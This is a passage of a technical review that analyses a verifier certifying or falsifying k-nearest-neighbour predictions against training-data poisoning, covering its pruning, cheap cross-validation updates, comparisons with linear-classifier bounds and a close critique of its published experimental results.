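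If every test input received the same label at every candidate k, from 1 up to a tenth of the data, test accuracy would be exactly the same at each k. Poisoned points too far from an input to vote could never change its prediction on their own, since switching to another k would not change the label. Their indirect influence through the choice of k would matter only in combination with deletions near the input.

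This is hardest to believe for the Letter dataset, which has 26 classes with about 730 training examples each, while k goes up to about 1,900. At the largest k, nearly 1,200 votes go to other letters even if every example of the predicted letter votes. The predicted letter can still win if those votes are spread over many classes, but it would have to stay ahead of every similar-looking letter at every k, for all 1,000 test inputs.

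The evidence on MNIST is more favourable. Quick certification requires the same predicted label at every k up to 6,000, and it succeeded for 90% of inputs at n = 1, so a minimum of zero is possible for at most 10%. However, Jia and colleagues found that accuracy on image data fell as k grew, which can happen only if some predicted labels change with k, although their features and values of k may have differed.

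There are also two ways in which the report could be accurate even though labels do change with k:

- **The program may have skipped some candidates.** In their introduction, Li and colleagues write that the pruning analyses both the selection of k and the prediction. The printed algorithm analyses only the prediction and loops over every candidate. If the program first discarded values of k that cross-validation could not select, many of the disagreeing ones would have disappeared.
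- **The search may have stopped too early to notice.** If the program worked upwards from k = 1 and generated sets as it went, it would often have falsified a prediction, or run out of time, before computing the minimum for a large k.

The second explanation would suit Letter, where the search falsified nearly everything within seconds. It doesn't apply to inputs that a finished search certified, because such a search has to consider every candidate. Some of the Iris results may come from finished searches, but k only goes up to 13 there and each class has about 45 training examples, so constant labels are quite plausible.

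The published results don't settle the matter. A simple, direct test that needs no verifier would be to label the test inputs at every candidate k and count the inputs whose label changes. If the count on Letter is well above zero, one of the two explanations above is probably right.

A user can protect the search by first computing the error intervals from the 2022 method and dropping every candidate value of k that they exclude. The intervals work best on large values of k, which are also the most likely to give a label other than the default. Fixing a narrower list of candidates in advance would also help.

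### Lower and upper bounds for linear classifiers

The same gap between what a proof can cover and what a search can find exists for other classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. They look for the smallest number of training labels that an attacker must flip to get a chosen label for one input, rather than fixing n. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they compute lower and upper bounds on it.

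The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into parts, solving the problem exactly on each part and adding up the answers. The sum can't exceed the true answer for the whole dataset, because any flips that work for the whole dataset also work within each part, but it can be much too low because each part may use a different line.

The upper bound comes from a classifier trained on the original data plus many copies of the input, all with the desired label. If this classifier gives the input that label, the upper bound is the number of original training points it misclassifies, because flipping their labels would produce a dataset that the classifier fits perfectly.

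A threshold n below the lower bound corresponds to "certified", one at or above the upper bound to "falsified", and anything between them to "unknown". The averages show how wide the middle region is:

| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 |
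| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

On the census data, the median lower bound was zero, but the bound exceeded 500 for 5% of inputs. The method is therefore useful for some individual predictions even where its average results look poor.

These bounds are also weaker evidence than the verdicts of Li and colleagues because they don't model how the victim trains the classifier. They depend on whether some linear classifier fits all the flipped labels, while real training usually allows a few mistakes. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels behind their upper bound and retrained, the input got the desired label in only 17% of cases on the digits but 93% on the loan data.

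The lower bound may be too high. On the loan data, an older tool that knows the training method proposed an average of 42 flips, while the lower bound averaged 111. Retraining after the proposed flips gave the desired label 46% of the time. The two averages cover partly different inputs, so the comparison only suggests that fewer flips than the bound can be enough in practice.

An exact analysis can include the training itself. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the attack, the training of a neural network and its prediction as a single optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible attack, which bounds the effect of every other attack. The method is sound and complete, like a finished search over removal sets, but their experiments cover only small models.

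The nearest-neighbour method could report bounds too, with almost no extra work. The smallest minimal violating removal over all candidates is a lower bound on the number of deletions needed, and any violating set that the search finds gives an upper bound. At 106, the lower bound is 1, from k = 3. Deleting both 105 and 108 changes the label whichever k is selected, so the upper bound is 2. Testing the four single deletions then shows that none of them is enough, so the exact answer is 2. For an input that ends as "unknown", the user could at least see the gap between the number of deletions proved necessary and the number found to be sufficient.

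## Repeating cross-validation cheaply for each subset

The search must choose k again for each removal set, and choosing k takes much longer than the vote that follows. On MNIST, one full run of cross-validation can take 30 minutes, which is the time limit Li and colleagues set for each input. A search that repeated cross-validation from scratch might therefore test only one removal set before time ran out. At that rate, testing all 60,000 ways to remove one training example would take more than three years.

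With ten groups, cross-validation compares each of the 60,000 images with the 54,000 in the other groups, then takes a vote on that image's label for every candidate k. With 6,000 candidates, this requires 3.2 billion distances and 360 million votes. Labelling one input requires 60,000 distances and one vote.

Thirty minutes allows five microseconds per vote, which is too short to find the neighbours again each time. The figure therefore seems to be for a program that finds each image's neighbours once and reuses them for every k. *Caching nearest neighbors*, an example in scikit-learn's documentation, works this way. It finds neighbours for the largest candidate k, and the classifier uses only as many as each smaller k needs. The program still has to build a new neighbour list for each removal set, because deleting a point changes the training data.

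### One stored run, then updates

Li and colleagues run the full cross-validation once, on the whole training set, to avoid repeating it for each removal set. They store the division into groups and, for each group and each candidate k, the list of misclassified points.

For a removal set R, the program deletes the points in R from their groups and changes each stored error list in three ways:

- Points in R leave the list, because cross-validation no longer tests them.
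- Points that the remaining voters now label correctly also leave the list.
- Points that were correct but that the remaining voters mislabel join the list.

It then computes the average errors with the new group sizes and selects k as usual. The result is exactly what a full run on the remaining points would give if those points stay in their original groups.

The stored run doesn't depend on the input, so one run can serve every input that the user wants to check.

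### Which points need a new vote

The first change needs no voting. To find the other two without testing every point again, the program takes new votes only for an "influenced set". A validation point belongs to it if all three of these conditions hold:

1. It is not in R.
2. At least one point in R is among its K_max nearest voters, where K_max is the largest candidate k.
3. Quick certification, run on this point's own voters with threshold n, fails.

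A point that fails any of these conditions is safe to skip. If it is in R, it is no longer tested. If R contains none of its K_max nearest voters, the same voters decide its label at every candidate k. If quick certification succeeds, removing up to n voters cannot change its label at any candidate k, and R has at most n points. A skipped point that was already misclassified stays misclassified and remains on the list.

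Finding the points that meet the second condition means looking up neighbours in reverse. For the case of one nearest neighbour, Korn and Muthukrishnan observed in *Influence Sets Based on Reverse Nearest Neighbor Queries* that deleting a point affects only the points that had it as their nearest neighbour, which are not always the points closest to it. In the eleven-point example, the three nearest neighbours of 101 are 100, 105 and 96, but 93 and 108 also have 101 among their three nearest. To avoid scanning every list, a program can keep an index from each training point to the validation points it can vote on.

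### Removing the point at 101

In leave-one-out cross-validation with candidates k = 1 and k = 3, the points 93, 96, 100, 105 and 108 have 101 among their three nearest neighbours. All five fail quick certification because each gets one label at k = 1 and the other at k = 3. The program therefore takes new votes for these five and skips the five points in the left clump.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
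| Stored errors | −3, 0, 2 | 0, 93, 96, 100, 101, 105, 108 |
| Leaves because it was removed | none | 101 |
| Errors that become correct | none | 93, 96, 105, 108 |
| Correct points that become errors | 100 | none |
| Updated errors | −3, 0, 2, 100 | 0, 100 |
| Error rate | 4/10 | 2/10 |

Cross-validation therefore selects k = 3, as it does in a full run.

The update takes ten votes (five points at two values of k), while a full run on the ten remaining points would take twenty. A stricter filter would need only five. At a given k, a point's vote can change only if R contains one of its k nearest voters and the fixed-k check fails at that k. Quick certification requires the point to get the same label at other values of k, but this filter doesn't. With it, the program would recheck point 100 at k = 1 and points 93, 96, 105 and 108 at k = 3, which are exactly the five votes that change.

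### When the saving fades

In the experiments, K_max was a tenth of the training set's size. Each of the N training points has a list of its N/10 nearest voters, so the average point appears on N/10 of these lists. Removing one point therefore changes the lists of about a tenth of the validation points.

If a removal set contains r points scattered independently through the data, the share of validation points with at least one removed neighbour is about

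$$1-0.9^{\,r}$$

This is 10% for one removal, 52% for seven and 90% for 22. At n = 180, removing a scattered set would leave almost no MNIST image with its neighbours intact. Looking for removed neighbours would then rule nothing out, and only quick certification could still reduce the work.

Quick certification also fails more often as n grows. If validation points pass it about as often as test inputs do, and if the two filters act independently, the work per scattered removal set is roughly as follows:

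| Dataset | Points removed | Validation points with a removed neighbour | Fail quick certification | Need a new vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| MNIST | 180 | nearly all | 25% | 25% |
| Letter | 190 | nearly all | at least 94% | at least 94% |

If a full MNIST run takes 30 minutes and the time is proportional to the number of votes, an update would take about 18 seconds for one removal and 7.5 minutes for 180 scattered removals. At 18 seconds each, the search would check about 100 removal sets before the time limit. With n = 1, pruning can leave up to 6,001 sets, which would explain why the search left 10% of MNIST inputs undecided at that threshold.

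For n = 180 the estimate looks too pessimistic. Li and colleagues report an average of 47 seconds per MNIST input. The 2% of inputs that ran out of time account for about 36 of those seconds. The remaining 11 seconds per input come to roughly 48 seconds for each input that the search falsified. Each of those needed at least one update, so the average update can't have taken much more than 48 seconds. A full run may have been faster than 30 minutes. The successful removal sets also probably weren't scattered. If a search starts by deleting the input's nearest neighbours, many of the deleted points appear on the same lists, so deleting 180 of them may affect little more of the data than deleting one.

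The number of lists a point appears on also varies around the average of a tenth. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, found that in data with many features, some points become "hubs", which appear on far more neighbour lists than others, while some points appear on almost none. Across 50 real datasets, this imbalance tended to grow with the number of features (a rank correlation of 0.62). Removing a hub therefore means updating many more lists than removing a point that appears on few or none. They mostly studied values of k much smaller than the dataset. When each list holds a tenth of the data, the imbalance is limited because a hub can appear on at most ten times the average number of lists.

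### Storing neighbours as well as errors

The published algorithm stores the groups and the error lists but not the neighbours, so as written it has to find the voters again for every point it rechecks. It may also be impossible to delete points from a ready-made search index, because many indexes that work well in practice support adding points efficiently but not removing them, according to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025).

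A verifier can avoid deletion by storing the K_max + n nearest voters of each validation point, sorted by distance, and skipping the removed ones when it counts votes. At least K_max voters remain, so the verifier can update without computing new distances. For MNIST, the lists have about 371 million entries and take up 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

One pass through an image's list of stored neighbours, from nearest to farthest, gives the vote at every candidate k. Rechecking a quarter of the MNIST images this way would take about 93 million simple steps, probably around a second in a compiled program. Rechecking all of them would take only four times as long, so the filter matters much less when the neighbours are stored.

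A program can also store the results of quick certification, because they depend on the validation point, its voters and n, but not on R or the input being checked. The published algorithm recomputes the influenced set in each update, but a program could compute it once and reuse it.

### Keeping each point in its group

The stored errors are a valid starting point only if the remaining points keep their groups, which ordinary software may not ensure. By default, scikit-learn's *KFold* uses consecutive blocks of the data as groups. If someone deletes an image from the first of ten MNIST blocks and splits the data again, the first image of each later block moves into the block before it, so nine images change groups. For random splits, scikit-learn's documentation recommends fixing the seed to get the same result each time, but the same seed splits a shorter list differently. The user therefore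 has to store a group number with each point.

The verdict can depend on whether the software keeps the original groups after a deletion or deals the remaining points afresh. Suppose the eleven points are again sorted and dealt alternately into two groups, which gives k = 3 and the label B for the input at 0.2. If the point at −3 is deleted and the original groups are kept, the average errors are 5/24 for k = 1 and 7/24 for k = 3. Cross-validation then selects k = 1, and the label changes to A, which falsifies the prediction. If the software instead deals the ten remaining points afresh, both candidates have an average error of 3/10, and the label depends on the tie-breaking rule.

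A user who redraws the groups therefore has to repeat any check that ended in the search, whether the verdict was "certified" or "falsified". The user can start by testing the old violating set on the new groups, but needs a new stored run before doing any updates.

### Shortcuts from ordinary cross-validation

Statisticians have found faster ways to compute leave-one-out errors for nearest neighbours. Kanagawa uses the fact that a training point together with its k nearest neighbours makes up the k + 1 nearest points to its own location. For regression, where the prediction is the average of the neighbours' values, this gives

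$$\text{leave-one-out error}(k)=\left(\frac{k+1}{k}\right)^2\times\text{training error}(k+1)$$

Both errors are mean squared errors. For the training error, every point counts as one of its own neighbours, so the program fits the model once instead of once per point. In Kanagawa's experiments, the direct method's running time grew in proportion to the dataset's size, while the formula's barely changed.

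The formula doesn't apply to majority votes, but a program can use the same underlying fact by finding the k + 1 nearest points and subtracting the point's own vote. This can go wrong if several training points share a location, because a point may then be missing from its own list of k + 1. An attacker can easily plant such duplicates. On wine data with many duplicate values, Kanagawa's formula selected k = 17 where the direct calculation selected 21. A classifier can avoid the problem by excluding each point by its index instead of relying on distance.

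For kernel classifiers, which give closer training points more weight, *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* suggests a different shortcut, which is to keep the kernel's original width for every reduced training set because choosing it again each time is slow. A robustness check can't keep the original k, because it has to test whether k changes.

The method closest to the verifier's problem is in *Exact Cross-Validation for kNN* (Celisse and Mary-Huard, 2011). It computes the average error of leave-p-out, which hides every possible set of p points in turn and predicts their labels from the rest. With two labels, the method does not need to list the sets, because a hidden point's voters always come from its k + p − 1 nearest neighbours, and the label counts there determine how often it is misclassified. With 5,000 points, p = 200 and k = 50, the exact calculation finished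 within a minute.

Hiding p points and testing one of them is the same as removing the other p − 1 and then running leave-one-out on that point, so the leave-p-out error equals the average leave-one-out error over all removal sets of exactly p − 1 points. A verifier could never list all of these sets for large p.

The average can still favour one k when deleting a particular removal set would make cross-validation select another. In the eleven-point example, leave-two-out averages over all eleven single deletions. The error is 36/110 for k = 1 and 62/110 for k = 3, so k = 1 looks better. But deleting either the point at 100 or the point at 101 makes cross-validation select k = 3, which changes the label at 0.2. To find such cases, the verifier still has to update the errors for individual removal sets.

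## Measured speed and certified rates

Because quick certification, pruning and cheap updates interact, only experiments can show how often the whole procedure reaches a verdict. Li and colleagues tested it in 2023 on six datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Training points | Test inputs | Classes | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Flower measurements | 135 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Digits | Small images of digits | 1,617 | 180 | 10 | 64 |
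| HAR | Smartphone sensor readings of people's movements | 9,784 | 515 | 6 | 561 |
| Letter | Printed capital letters | 18,999 | 1,000 | 26 | 16 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 36 |
| CIFAR10 | Small colour photographs | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 288 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the 36 features must come from some preprocessing step, which the paper does not describe.

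Cross-validation used ten groups, and k could range from 1 to a tenth of the training set's size. To simulate poisoning, Li and colleagues drew a random number no larger than n and inserted that many copies of training examples with randomly changed features and labels. Full enumeration had a limit of 7,200 seconds per input, and every other method had 1,800. Everything ran on a single thread of a 3 GHz server.

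For comparison, they also reimplemented their 2022 method, which bounds the selectable k with error intervals, and the vote-gap theorem of Jia and colleagues. Both can certify a prediction but can't falsify one.

### Agreement with full enumeration

Enumeration gives the true answer when it finishes, which limited this comparison to the two smallest datasets. The entries count test inputs, and the times are averages per input:

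| Test | Enumeration: certified / falsified / unknown | Time | 2022 method: certified / unknown | 2023 method: certified / falsified / unknown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, n = 1 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 49 s | 14 / 1 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 1 s |
| Iris, n = 2 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 3,086 s | 13 / 2 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 5 s |
| Iris, n = 3 | 0 / 1 / 14 | 6,721 s | 11 / 4 | 13 / 1 / 1 | 120 s |
| Digits, n = 1 | 0 / 1 / 179 | 7,168 s | 172 / 8 | 179 / 1 / 0 | 3 s |

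On Iris with n = 2, the 2023 method reached the same verdicts as enumeration about 600 times faster. (The paper's text credits the 2022 method with 11 certified inputs in this test, but that is its result for n = 3.)

Enumeration ran out of time on almost all the Digits inputs, so the 2023 paper has no true answers for that dataset. The 2022 slides by Li and colleagues do, because enumeration was allowed to run longer, taking 8,032 seconds per input. They report that the 2022 method was 96.1% accurate on Digits with n = 1, and 93.3% accurate on Iris with n = 1 and n = 2.

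The slides don't define accuracy, but all three figures are consistent with it being the share of inputs that the method handled correctly, by certifying the robust ones and leaving the others uncertified. On Digits, the method correctly certified 172 inputs and correctly left one uncertified, which makes 173 out of 180, or 96.1%. This supports the 2023 method's result that 179 predictions are robust and one is not.

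These checks mostly test the program, since both kinds of verdict are correct by construction. They include very few non-robust predictions, with only one on Iris and one on Digits.

The slides also list unexplained times of 16 minutes for MNIST and 25 minutes for CIFAR10. These are probably the times for a whole run over 10,000 test images, including the bounds on k, which the program computes only once. They can't be times per input, because the 2023 paper reports about one second per input for the same method on both datasets. A whole run would average 0.1 to 0.15 seconds per image, so the 2023 paper's "1 second" would be rounded up.

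### Results at large thresholds

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues set n to about 2% of the training set for Iris, 1% for the medium-sized datasets and 0.3% for the two largest. The first four columns of results are for the 2023 method:

| Dataset | n | Certified | Falsified | Unknown | Time per input | Unknown, 2022 method | Unknown, vote gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 s | 26.7% | 100% |
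| Digits | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 s | 19.4% | 100% |
| HAR | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 s | 28.3% | 100% |
| Letter | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 s | 94.5% | 100% |
| MNIST | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 s | 25.0% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 s | 64.0% | 90.0% |

The HAR verdicts add up to only 99.4%, which leaves about three of the 515 inputs unaccounted for.

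Li and colleagues emphasise that their method settled every CIFAR10 case, while the 2022 method settled 36% and the vote gap 10%. But the 2022 method certified just as many CIFAR10 predictions. On every dataset except Iris, the shares certified by the new and 2022 methods differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, and on Digits the older method is slightly ahead, at 80.6%. Almost all of the improvement comes from finding counterexamples for predictions that the older method left unknown.

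A user of the 2022 method couldn't tell whether the 94.5% of Letter inputs it left unknown were fragile or the analysis was too coarse. The counterexamples show that nearly all of them were fragile. On MNIST, at most 77% of the tested predictions can be robust, and the 2022 method had already certified 75%.

The MNIST result also suggests that the error intervals contributed very little. Quick certification alone produced all of the 75% that the new method certified, and the 2022 method certified the same percentage even though it also ruled out some values of k. This is consistent with the difficulty of ruling out the smallest values of k.

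It is more surprising that such a crude check misses so few robust predictions, probably because cross-validation usually selected a small k. With n = 180, an input fails the check at k = 1 if one of its 181 nearest points has a different label. Deleting the points closer than that one changes the vote, and this is a real counterexample if cross-validation still selects k = 1. If it selects k = 3 instead, two points with the same rival label among the nearest 183 are enough. Most inputs near a class boundary would meet either condition.

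### Why Letter and CIFAR10 have low certified rates

The thresholds differ much more as shares of a class than as percentages of the training set. On Letter, the k = 1 check requires the nearest 191 points to have the same label, and 191 is more than a quarter of the roughly 730 training examples per class. On HAR, the check requires 98 points, or 6% of an average class, and on MNIST it requires 181 points, or 3%.

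Letter's low certified rate is therefore weak evidence that letters are unusually easy to poison. If n were 3% of an average class, the check would require only the nearest 23 points to agree, and the rate would probably be much higher.

CIFAR10's certified share is less than half of MNIST's, even though the 151 points required are also about 3% of a class, so class size doesn't explain the difference. The nearest neighbours of a CIFAR10 photograph probably have more mixed labels, because images of cats and dogs can have similar features. If so, better features would raise the certified rate, as CLIP features did in the experiments by Jia and colleagues.

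### Where the time goes

The average times combine inputs that finish almost at once with a few that reach the time limit. On Iris with n = 3, one of the 15 inputs ran for the full 1,800 seconds, which alone adds 120 seconds to the average. On Digits, timeouts account for about 18 seconds of the 19-second average.

If we subtract the timeouts and assume that quick certificates take almost no time, the estimated time for each falsified input is about 4 seconds on Letter, 26 on HAR, 48 on MNIST and 870 on CIFAR10. The computation needed to measure distances within a training set rises in the same order. The square of the number of training points times the number of features is about 6 billion for Letter, 54 billion for HAR, 130 billion for MNIST and 720 billion for CIFAR10.

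The time grows about 200-fold from Letter to CIFAR10, and the work of computing distances grows about 125-fold. This rough match suggests that a successful search needs a similar, small number of updates on each dataset. If so, the search is slow on CIFAR10 because each update takes a long time, and storing the neighbours would speed it up more than a better search order would.

### Why one poisoned point can be harder to settle than 180

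On MNIST, the share of unknown verdicts falls from 10% at n = 1 to 2% at n = 180, even though the larger threshold allows far more removal sets.

Quick certification gets strictly harder as n grows, so every input that fails it at n = 1 also fails it at n = 180. If Li and colleagues used the same test images for both thresholds, the 25% that failed at n = 180 include the 10% that were unknown at n = 1. At most 2% of the images were still unknown at n = 180, so the search found counterexamples for at least four fifths of that 10%.

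Those inputs probably have a great many violating sets at n = 180 but few or none at n = 1, where the search has to check most of its list.

At n = 1, the search is manageable on a smaller dataset such as Digits, where it settled all 180 inputs in an average of 3 seconds each. It had at most 1,617 single deletions to try, compared with 60,000 on the larger dataset, and measuring all the distances takes less than 1/700 of the work.

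The MNIST unknowns at n = 1 may therefore be fairly easy to resolve. If a program stored each image's sorted neighbours and rechecked only about 1% of the images after each deletion, an update would take about 0.04 seconds at 93 million steps a second. Even 6,001 removal sets would then take around four minutes, well within the limit.

On Iris, the difficulty grows with n instead. The search settled every flower at n = 1 and n = 2 but left one unknown at n = 3, where the full list has 410,175 removal sets. Robust and nearly robust inputs get harder to settle as the list grows, while inputs with many counterexamples get easier.

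### The vote-gap baseline

The vote-gap method left every input unknown on four datasets. Because it also covers altered points, it can't certify anything unless k is at least 2n (32 for Digits, 194 for HAR and 380 for Letter).

Li and colleagues don't report the selected values of k, but the results at small thresholds are some evidence of them. On Iris with n = 1, the method certified none of the 15 inputs. A unanimous vote among three neighbours would have been enough to certify an input, so k was probably 1. On Digits with n = 1, it certified 170 of 180 inputs, almost as many as the 2022 method's 172, so k must have been at least 2. The drop to zero at n = 16 suggests that k was below 32.

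MNIST and CIFAR10 don't fit this pattern. The method certified 61.9% of MNIST inputs at n = 180, which requires k to be at least 360, and 10% of CIFAR10 inputs at n = 150, which requires at least 300. Cross-validation would be unlikely to choose such large values, because Jia and colleagues found that accuracy without an attack was higher at smaller k on both datasets. Li and colleagues note that this method needs k to be set by hand, so they may have chosen a large value, such as the 5,000 Jia and colleagues used. In that case, the vote-gap results for these two datasets are for a different classifier from the one the other methods analysed.

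The unknown rates therefore can't show which proof technique is better, especially as the methods don't guard against the same attacks.

### Random insertions

The verdicts hold regardless of how the poisoned points got into the training set, but the certified rates depend on which points Li and colleagues inserted. A certificate at k = 1 requires unanimous neighbours, so a single mislabelled point in a dense part of the data can prevent many nearby inputs from being certified.

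Suppose all 180 inserted points were ordinary MNIST images with wrong labels. Each would be among the 181 nearest points of about 0.3% of inputs, so an input would have 0.54 of them nearby on average. If they were spread independently, about 42% of inputs would have at least one, and quick certification would fail on nearly all of those. If the random changes instead moved the inserted points far from the real images, the points would hardly affect the certified rate. The paper doesn't report the size of the changes, the number of points inserted in each experiment, or the range of results from repeated random draws.

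An attacker would choose the points more carefully. Vartanian and colleagues provide a greedy algorithm that builds insertion attacks for any k and any number of points, and a slower search that can be stopped at any time to return the best attack so far. Nobody seems to have run the verifier on training sets poisoned in this way. Doing so would show how many predictions remain certifiable during a serious attack, and whether the verifier falsifies the ones that the attack has changed.

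A falsified rate is not an attack success rate. The search picks a separate removal set for each input, so a rate of 64% on CIFAR10 doesn't mean that removing one set of 150 points could change 64% of the predictions. The removal sets may also consist largely of clean points. Li and colleagues don't report how often the sets contained inserted points, or how often the insertions had changed a predicted label.

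### How many inputs did they test?

MNIST and CIFAR10 each include 10,000 test images, but the 2023 method was probably run on far fewer. At 558 seconds per image, the full CIFAR10 test set would take about 65 days on one thread.

The percentages also suggest that the two methods were tested on different samples. All the 2023 method's results on Digits, MNIST and CIFAR10 are whole-number percentages, as they would be with 100 test inputs. Its falsified rate of 19.0% on Digits isn't possible with 180 inputs, because 34 of them make 18.9% and 35 make 19.4%. The 2022 method's unknown rate of 19.4% matches 35 out of 180. The difference in samples could explain why the older method appears to certify slightly more.

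If the sample was 100 images, the certified rate of 75% on MNIST could be from about 66% to 83% for the whole collection, and the 36% on CIFAR10 could be from 27% to 46%. Even if all 100 CIFAR10 inputs were settled, about 3% of the full collection could remain unknown. The Iris rates are even less precise, since each flower counts for 6.7 percentage points. The broad pattern still holds, because the large differences between datasets are well outside these margins.

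### Missing accuracy figures and replications

The paper doesn't report how accurate the classifiers were. The 36% certified on CIFAR10 may include some photographs that the classifier mislabelled. Readers also can't tell whether certified predictions were right more often than falsified ones, which would matter to a user who discards every falsified prediction.

All the measurements of the complete procedure come from one research group. Yannan Li, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang developed both the 2022 and the 2023 methods, implemented the competing methods they tested against, and wrote the related paper on fairness with flipped labels. The conference page for the 2023 paper lists no code.

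No public code, independent replication or direct successor appears to exist as of late 2026. Later work on related problems, such as FCert, LeFCert and the neural-network certificates of Sosnin and colleagues, uses different methods.

A partial replication would not take much computing. Iris and Digits take only seconds per input at n = 1, and enumeration can check every Iris verdict at n = 2 in about 13 hours. For the larger datasets, publishing the selected k, the classifier's accuracy and the number of inserted points would answer most of the questions the original experiments leave open.
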